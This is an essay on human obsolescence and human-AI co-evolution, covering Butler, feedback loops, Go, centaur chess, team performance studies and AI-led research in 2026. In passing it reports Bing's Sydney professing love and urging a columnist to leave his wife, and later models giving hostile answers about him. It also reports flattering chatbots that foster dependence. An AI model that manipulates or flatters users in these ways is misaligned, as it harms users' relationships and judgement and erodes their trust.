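# Human-machine co-evolution and the question of human obsolescence

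## What would it mean for humans to become obsolete?

Human obsolescence is the prospect that people might no longer be needed in roles that only they have been able to fill: worker, citizen, companion and decision-maker. Machines have taken over single tasks for centuries, but artificial intelligence (AI), software that does what used to take human thought, has widened the question to nearly every role at once. Economists, political theorists, biologists and philosophers now argue over it. Some describe the process behind it as human-machine co-evolution, in which people and machines shape each other. The ideas of obsolescence and co-evolution both predate the computer.

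### Butler's argument

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) applied the reasoning of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to engines and clocks. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He argued that people keep and improve useful machines and abandon the rest, so human use does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He thought pocket watches might one day drive clocks to extinction in this way.

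Butler observed that people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected that power to become for machines what intellect has been for people. He also saw more and more people spending their days tending machines or their whole lives improving them. He concluded that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

Butler thought that people might live quite comfortably in that condition, because machines need people to build, feed and repair them and so would have reason to look after people. That reason would disappear once machines could produce and maintain other machines without help. Butler noted that people have every interest in bringing that day closer, and machinery was already helping to make machinery in 1863.

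Samuel Butler ended "Darwin among the Machines" by calling for the destruction of every machine, adding that if people found this impossible, it proved that their servitude had begun. That inference is weak, because a society that would starve without its machines may depend on them only as it depends on wheat, which does not make people servants. Dependence becomes subjection only when the thing people depend on has aims of its own or is controlled by somebody else.

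Butler recalled in a later preface to *Erewhon* that he rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865. It grew into three chapters of the novel, which he published anonymously in 1872. The Erewhonians have destroyed most of their machines, and the narrator translates the treatise that explains why, "The Book of the Machines". The treatise argues that the danger lies in how fast machines are changing, rather than in any existing machine, and sees little chance that human bodies and minds will keep pace. It calls for destroying the more advanced machines while people still can, though it admits that they are harmless in themselves. It also observes that machines still depend on human senses. When one locomotive whistles, another gives way only because its driver hears the whistle. The treatise suggests that machines will probably stop needing the driver's hearing in time.

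It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant all this. When some reviewers took the chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense, he denied it and hinted that his target was a different book that misused analogy. His objection to misused analogy also applies to his own chapters. In the last of the three chapters of *The Book of the Machines*, Butler describes a treatise that sorts machines into genera and species and finds signs of a common ancestor. But a family tree of clocks can closely resemble one of reptiles even if different mechanisms produced them.

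### Two senses of co-evolution

In biology, co-evolution means reciprocal natural selection. Two populations each contain heritable variation, and each affects which variants in the other leave more offspring, so both lineages change over the generations. Deep flowers favour moths with long tongues, and long-tongued moths favour deeper flowers. More loosely, co-evolution is any change in which two parties each alter the conditions under which the other develops, even if no genes change. For example, towns widen their streets for cars, and carmakers then build wider cars.

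Butler's account fits the loose sense of co-evolution much better. Machine designs varied and later machines inherited features from earlier ones, but humans did the selecting, so the process was more like dog breeding than natural selection. He described new habits and a new dependence in humans, but no heritable change. Strict co-evolution between people and AI is hard to believe over a period of decades because they change at different rates. A human generation takes about 25 years, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, completed training runs for three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

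Most claims about people and AI need only the loose sense of co-evolution. These include the claims that chatbots change how people write while people's writing changes the chatbots, that workers lose skills they hand over, and that governments grow less attentive to citizens they can do without. The claim that natural selection will favour machines over people requires AI systems that copy themselves with heritable variation, so that some variants leave more copies than others, but it does not require any change in human genes. The claim that people and machines could fuse into a new kind of organism is the most demanding, because the two would have to reproduce as one unit, as the cells of an animal do. Evidence that people and chatbots influence each other is easy to find, but it does not establish either of these stronger claims.

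### Five kinds of obsolescence

Humans can only be obsolete in a particular role, and arguments about AI often conflate different roles. Task obsolescence, the narrowest kind, occurs when a machine does a particular job, such as translating a contract, so well or so cheaply that nobody needs a person for it. Economic obsolescence would mean that people in general could no longer earn a living by working, because employers could get the same output from machines for less.

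Political obsolescence is a loss of leverage. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and people have bargained by threatening to stop. A state that relied on machines instead could withstand a general strike. Social obsolescence would occur if people went to machines for friendship, love or art and stopped seeking one another out. Evolutionary obsolescence, which Butler had in mind, would mean that machines and their descendants inherit the Earth while the human line dwindles or ends. The roboticist Hans Moravec later welcomed this prospect.

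Becoming obsolete in one sense does not entail becoming obsolete in another. People still breed horses for sport and company, although engines have taken over their work. Human chess championships still draw crowds, many years after programs began outplaying the best grandmasters. Pensioners no longer sell their labour, but political parties still seek their votes.

These examples show that people can lose one role without losing all the others. But the obsolescence in each example is only partial. Workers' taxes help pay for the pension, and the state still needs those workers. The examples therefore don't settle whether people would lose their political leverage as a result if everyone lost economic value at once. Much of the disagreement about AI is over that question.

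The example of the horse also shows the difference between being needed and being valued. People need something if one of their purposes would fail without it, and they value it if they care what happens to it.

Being needed is different from being valued. Parents value a newborn they don't need, and a general may badly need conscripts whose deaths he would not mourn. Being needed is poor protection by itself, since people need sheep and kill them for meat. But unlike affection, it can protect people from those who don't care about them. A ruler who is indifferent to his subjects still has to feed them if he wants their labour. People whom nobody needs must rely on someone's goodwill, or on laws that someone continues to enforce.

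### Where AI stands in late 2026

An AI model is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text and other data. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software or machines. Developers usually build one by adding software that gives a model tools and returns the results to it. Training and running these systems takes compute, or computing resources, which engineers usually measure in operations per second. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people do, though The Indian Express describes it as a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. If AI reached only that second level, the remaining tasks might still employ a great many people.

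The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR estimates it has a 50% chance of completing. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the agent on it six times, and fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a human time *t*, the estimated chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(*b* ln *t* − *a*)), where *a* and *b* are fitted to the data. The horizon is the *t* at which this chance equals one half, exp(*a*/*b*). On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

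Even a reliable time horizon would not show how many jobs AI could do, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are closer to those of a capable newcomer than to those of someone who knows the project. The scale is also uneven. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) recalculated it for 26 AI systems and found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. The speed of the trend is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, while a plausible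 systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, gives newer results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The models' judgment lags behind, since METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations useful when they asked models to design some, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

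OpenAI's figures on its own research show the same unevenness. Its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute. The same staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models.

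Forecasts have moved quickly, above all at the AI Futures Project, which regularly estimates when AI will reach certain milestones. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with such a system would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The August update shortened the forecasts slightly, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to that milestone. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, there will be an AI researcher that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers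 working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. AGI in the full sense would also have to do physical work.

The biggest reason for the change was a METR study, which estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the study. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

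Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the extrapolations themselves. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. But OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand to agents as the models improved. If they handed over harder ones, the success rates would understate the models' progress.

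## How are people and AI systems already changing each other?

Researchers are measuring how AI changes the people who use it and how those people change it in return. Much of this work concerns recommenders, programs that suggest videos, products, routes or people to follow based on a user's past choices or requests. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a feedback loop between recommenders and their users.

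Suppose a video service suggests ten films. A viewer picks one, and the service records the choice. The company later retrains the recommender on millions of such records, so it suggests more films like the ones people picked. The next viewers choose from the new list, and their choices are used in the next round of training. After a few rounds, the records no longer show what viewers would have chosen without recommendations, because earlier versions of the recommender determined what most of them saw.

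Librarians, friends and television adverts made recommendations long before AI did, but Pedreschi and colleagues argue that AI has magnified five features of this influence: pervasiveness, persuasiveness, traceability, speed and complexity. Nearly every online platform runs a recommender, which can persuade because the platform has enough data about each user to tailor its suggestions. The platform also records every suggestion and response, and companies can retrain the system quickly, with little human oversight. So many users and products interact that the results are hard to foresee. In 2017, for example, navigation apps sent so many drivers off crowded highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways, even though each route made sense for the driver who took it. Traceability matters most to the feedback loop between people and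 recommenders, because companies need a record of people's responses to retrain the system.

### A loop in numbers

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a simple model in which one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. The urn represents both the crime record and the rule for assigning patrols.

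Let the officer find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to B 52.4% of the time (11/21). If the urn holds *a* red and *b* black balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is

0.11*b* / (0.10*a* + 0.11*b*).

If the urn starts half black, 52.4% of new balls are black, which is the correct figure. But once the whole urn is 52.4% black, the officer visits B more often, and 54.8% of new balls are black. When the urn reaches 54.8%, the figure for new balls rises to 57.1%. The share of black is always higher among the new balls than in the urn, so the urn's share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets every patrol.

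The urn fails even when the two districts have identical crime rates. If it starts with one ball of each colour, it settles on a random split, and every split is equally likely. The officer never learns that the rates are equal, because each patrol gives information only about the district it visits.

With rates as close as 10% and 11%, however, the drift is very slow. On the model's average path, if the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, it takes about 150,000 recorded crimes for B to get two thirds of the patrols. The drift is much faster when the gap is wider and the system forgets old data. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use there and giving each ball a 1% chance of vanishing each day. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all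 of them. Adding crimes that residents report themselves reduced the error but did not remove it.

They correct for this by discarding some of the data. If the system sends the officer to A on 90% of days, it should discard 90% of the crimes the officer finds there, and only 10% of those found in B. With equal crime rates, the two districts then contribute equally to the record, since 90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9. In the urn, the officer draws a second ball after finding a crime and adds a new one only if the two draws differ in colour. New balls are then added in proportion to the true crime rates, whatever the urn already holds. In simulation, the same filter brought the predictions of PredPol, a commercial policing program, close to the correct shares, though they stayed noisy.

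The correction works only if officers find crime at the rate it happens. If they search people more often in one district, or if residents of the other district don't call the police because they distrust them, the filtered data will still be wrong. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their model also leaves out any change in the residents, who commit the same amount of crime throughout.

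### Bias that passes through a machine

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot tested whether AI changes people's judgement. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

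New participants judged each set, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before they worked with the network, they had answered "more sad" about half the time. In the last block of trials with it, they answered "more sad" 61% of the time, even before seeing the network's answer for that set. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people, the bias did not grow at any step.

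The network exaggerated the bias because its training data were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with 3% of them switched towards "sad", its bias was exactly 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias towards "sad", it classified every set as sad. The random labels contained no other pattern to learn, so the best way to predict them was to always give the more common answer.

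People also trusted the network more than they trusted each other. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with another person. When the researchers labelled human answers as an AI's, people changed their own in 32% of disagreements, so most of the difference came from the label.

The same mechanism can improve judgement. In another task, people estimated what share of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while a biased algorithm pushed their estimates to the right. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the accurate one had affected them more.

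Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with a commercial product. When they asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results were white men. People who saw these images, unlike those who saw abstract patterns, became more likely to pick a white man from a row of faces as the probable financial manager. The researchers measured the change soon after people saw the images, so it may fade.

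### What Go players learned from machines

The board game Go offers a longer record. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other programs stronger than any human soon followed. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to estimate how much each of 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The quality of play barely changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game.

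The evidence suggests that players did more than memorise the machines' moves to achieve this. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's first choice, and those moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before.

A comparison in South Korea makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that Go players serving in the army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, which could explain some of the difference.

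The claim in the title, that AI helped by increasing novelty, has weaker support. Before 2016, a player's first departure from known play scored 0.61 points below other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards the gap shrank to 0.09, but new moves were still slightly worse than familiar ones, and familiar moves had improved as well.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, tracked the first two moves of 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings shifted abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the 1930s had overturned opening theory without computers. Later Go programs, which trained without human games, largely settled on openings that people already used. These findings are compatible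 with those of Shin and colleagues, who examined the first 60 moves of each game, because players can improve their later moves while still starting with the same two.

Ideas that come from machines can persist among people after contact with the machines ends. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, recruited 1,155 people for a puzzle in which players move through a network and collect points. The best strategy, which people tend to avoid, is to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five successive generations of eight players who could learn from the generation before. In half the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were programs trained on 1,000 networks.

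Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups found the best strategy. In 9 of the 15 mixed groups, human players in every later generation used it, although the machines were present only in the first. Up to half the players in those groups could also describe it in words. Brinkmann and colleagues designed the puzzle so that its solution would be hard for people to find, easy to copy and visibly better than the alternatives. Few discoveries meet all three conditions. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has not given biologists new intuitions, so they must keep using it. Go players, by contrast, still choose their own moves, which protects them from deskilling, the loss of an ability through relying on a machine instead of practicing it.

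### Chatbot words in human speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, above all "delve", far more often than people do. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for those words in podcasts (2024: *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*). Speech is a better test than writing because nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into a live conversation. They used a classifier that was about 90% accurate to select unscripted episodes, which left 737,083 hours of talk.

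To measure ChatGPT's effect on word use, researchers built a comparison for each word from other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They attributed any later gap between the word and its comparison to ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the comparison predicted. Its use did not rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a statistically credible margin.

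Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the predicted level, as more people came to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less ridicule, stayed at its increased level.

The podcasts cannot show whether speakers picked up these words from a chatbot or from other people who had. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". When people later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. People pick up words from human partners in much the same way, but one company's model can repeat the words it tends to use to hundreds of millions of people rather than a few.

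### Sydney

Public writing about chatbots can also influence later chatbots. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, in its Bing search engine. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose published the transcript, the story received worldwide coverage, and Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

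The coverage became part of the public web, where AI companies gather training text. In August 2024, Roose wrote that chatbots from other companies had begun to give hostile answers about him. Meta's Llama 3 model ended one tirade with the statement that it hated him. Users have also reported getting later models to imitate Sydney's manner.

The most likely explanation is that these models learned from the coverage of Sydney. A language model learns which words tend to follow others, so an article that quotes a menacing chatbot is also an example of how a chatbot might talk. But the evidence consists of scattered replies, and companies rarely disclose what they train on. A chatbot that can search the web might also find the articles while answering. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to train two copies of a model, one without the Sydney stories, and compare their answers.

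### Is this co-evolution?

Even in its loose sense, co-evolution requires influence in both directions. *AGI imagined* (Zilberman, 2026) similarly distinguishes co-evolution, in which influence is reciprocal and cyclic, from co-existence, in which people and AI merely operate side by side. Most of the evidence covers only part of the cycle.

| Case | Do people change the AI? | Does the AI change people? | Does the cycle repeat? |
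|---|---|---|---|
| Policing (Ensign and colleagues) | Yes, through crime records | Only where officers go | In simulation |
| Faces (Glickman and Sharot) | Yes, in one round of training | Yes | No |
| Go (Shin and colleagues) | AlphaGo learned from human games, but later programs did not | Yes | No |
| Puzzle (Brinkmann and colleagues) | No | Yes, over four human generations | No |
| Podcasts (Yakura and colleagues) | Possibly | Yes | Not shown |
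| Sydney | Probably, through news stories | It gave them something to write about | Anecdotes only |

The word "delve" may come closest to a full cycle of people and AI changing each other. People wrote the text that trained ChatGPT, ChatGPT made the word fashionable, and people then grew tired of it. Yakura and colleagues also found that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, has a much weaker preference for the word. If OpenAI changed the model because users complained, then people and AI did change each other, but the weaker preference could also be a by-product of new training methods.

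Flattery may be another way that people and AI systems change each other. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair a quarrel, but that users still trust and prefer them, according to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. Training models on users' preferences would then make them more flattering. To show that this is happening, researchers would have to follow the same users and the same product through several rounds of training.

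When users' tastes narrow, hardly anyone outside the companies can tell whether the recommender narrowed them or followed a change already under way. Pedreschi and colleagues specify what the data would have to contain for each round: what the system recommended, how users responded, and how the company retrained the system on those responses. Existing datasets usually record only the users' choices, and outsiders don't know how often companies retrain.

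Some authors use "evolution" even more loosely. In *Human–AI Coevolution*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that humans must evolve as AI advances. They mean that people should learn to check its answers, supervise its work and set rules for it. Each person has to learn these skills anew.

### Could AI change human genes?

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* (2024), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks speculated about how everyday uses of AI, rather than catastrophes, might affect human genetic evolution. Matchmaking software influences who has children with whom, and artificial companions might lead some people to have none. Brooks also suggested that handing mental work to computers could favour smaller brains.

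AI could plausibly have some genetic effect, because anything that changes who has children can change which genes become common. But AI would have to lead people with certain heritable traits to have more children than others. A fall in births across the whole population would not be enough. Smaller brains, for instance, would spread only if people who had them had more children, and nobody has shown that AI has any such effect.

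The change would also be slow. Biologists estimate the response to selection with the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*. *S* is the difference between the average parent, weighted by number of children, and the average person, *h*² is the share of the trait's variation that comes from inherited differences, and *R* is the change in the next generation. Suppose AI companions led sociable people to have enough extra children that *S* was 0.05 standard deviations, and *h*² was 0.4. Average sociability would rise by 0.02 standard deviations per generation. At 25 years per generation, a shift of half a standard deviation would take about 625 years.

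AI companies replace their models within months. By the time a child born at ChatGPT's launch finishes school, the chatbots of that launch year will be obsolete, and any advantage they gave to some kinds of people may have vanished or reversed. Dairy farming changed human genes by favouring adults who could digest milk, but this happened over thousands of years, during which milk stayed much the same.

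## When people work with AI, do they stay useful, skilled and in charge?

Go players learn from programs and then compete without them. Most people who use AI at work use it while doing the job, so what matters is how the person and the AI perform together. The person may improve the AI's work or make it worse, may keep or lose the skill to work alone, and may make the decisions or only approve them. Chess players learned what a person adds to a strong machine decades before most office workers faced the same question.

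### Centaur chess

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov at what he called "advanced chess", in which each player had a computer at the board to check his calculations. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but the León match ended 3–3. He later explained that the computers had removed his advantage in calculating tactics.

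Chess players came to call teams of humans and computers centaurs. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mix of humans and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on human-AI systems, draws the usual lesson that the winning teams had the best methods of working with their computers, rather than the best players or machines. Many people took this as a sign that humans and AI would stay partners.

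The partnership in chess did not last. The amateurs had been good at judging which program to trust in which kind of position, and which moves the programs should examine for longer. As the programs improved, their mistakes became rarer and harder for a person to recognise. A player who overrules a modern program will usually pick a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

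Human chess remained popular throughout. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, and it bans players for taking the computer help that centaurs relied on. Its members want to see what people can do unaided. A patient waiting for a diagnosis has no interest in that, so chess shows that a human activity can survive superhuman machines only where people care who performs it.

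### Does the team beat the machine?

Outside chess, the evidence comes from experiments that measure people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

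On the measures the researchers chose, people working with AI did considerably better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Teams of people and AI outperformed either alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Teams also did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, in which people choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and seemed to do better when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (0.19). The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

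One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss suggests why it matters so much whether the person or the AI is better at the task. People used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Because a review is either fake or genuine, overruling the AI either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right one with a wrong one. People must have overruled four more right answers than wrong ones in every hundred reviews to lower accuracy from 73% to 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help.

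If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45) and 95% of the birds. On birds, the two together achieved most of the possible gain over the better of them working alone, but on reviews they achieved none. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, each time AI overtakes people at a task, their involvement will go from improving the results to worsening them, as happened in chess.

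Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new studies of generative AI (which produces text, images or other content) and adds them to a running analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the results as of 26 October, from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. As in the earlier set, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35).

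Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis include the AI working alone. The rest can show that people do better with AI, but not whether the people contributed anything, since a person who copied every answer from a superior machine would also improve. The analysis also relied on AI agents to screen papers and extract data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. It includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the systems it covers were out of date by October.

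The most hopeful result comes from the 2026 analysis, in which teams that divided the labour did better relative to the stronger partner working alone. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. In more than 95% of its systems, the AI gave advice on a whole problem and a person then made the final choice. The 2026 analysis has more experiments with divided labour, but this is still an exploratory result, since those studies may have differed in other ways too. The finding makes sense, though, because a person who handles only the parts that people do well has fewer chances to overrule the AI when it is right.

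Employers may also keep a person on the team for other reasons, such as a law that requires a doctor's signature or the risk of a rare but catastrophic error, even if that person doesn't improve average accuracy. These reasons justify keeping the person only if he or she actually catches the rare errors.

### Who does the research at an AI company?

The companies that build AI are likely to be among the first to find out how much human help it needs. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models were leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leading" means AL4 on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL4 the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, the level below, it does large portions of a task under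 close direction. The full scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human involved.

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. So people still took part in all the work Anthropic measured, but they were quickly shifting from doing it to supervising it.

Anthropic based the figure on internal records such as Slack messages, which its own models rated. A model might overrate work that resembles its own, or miss a decision that researchers made in conversation and didn't record. Outsiders can't check the figure, and *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, says that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

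Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model and further money for computing. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. The human researchers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

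They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, although 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a question beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. The agents also started with hypotheses much like the human researchers' own, but they tested these on small or artificial datasets, gave up the ambitious ones within ten hours, and spent less than half of the money for the model. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

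The agents had good evidence that their papers were weak. A separate copy of the model reviewed their drafts over about fifteen rounds, never recommended acceptance, and made many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have redesigned the experiments.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already chosen their own approach to each question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when one test was repeated with it, but both companies have released stronger models since. AI has improved very fast on narrower research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published studies in a benchmark called CORE-Bench when given the code and data. Fifteen months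 later, they had nearly solved the benchmark.

Anthropic's number and these rejections are compatible. Anthropic counts a task as led by Claude if a person gives the instruction and checks the outcome, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked the agents to decide what would count as an answer. People seem to be most useful in AI research for choosing questions and recognising dead ends, which agrees with the OpenAI researchers who credited people with most of the key ideas behind their models. This work may not need many people, but it needs people with good judgement, which researchers have usually acquired by doing the engineering that agents now do.

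### The ironies of automation

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants, steel mills and aircraft, where computers had taken over much of the routine control. She argued that engineers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operators must then watch the machine and take over when it fails.

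Bainbridge saw that automation undermines both of these duties. People make poor monitors because they can't pay close attention for long to a screen on which almost nothing happens. Operators who rarely run the process by hand also get worse at it, yet they take control only when something unusual has gone wrong and the job demands the most skill. The first operators of an automated plant cope because they learned the work before the computers arrived, but their successors will not have had that chance. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

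Her argument is persuasive for any job in which a person is the backup. The best evidence so far on whether the loss of skill is large enough to matter comes from medicine.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software, and compared colonoscopies that doctors did without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

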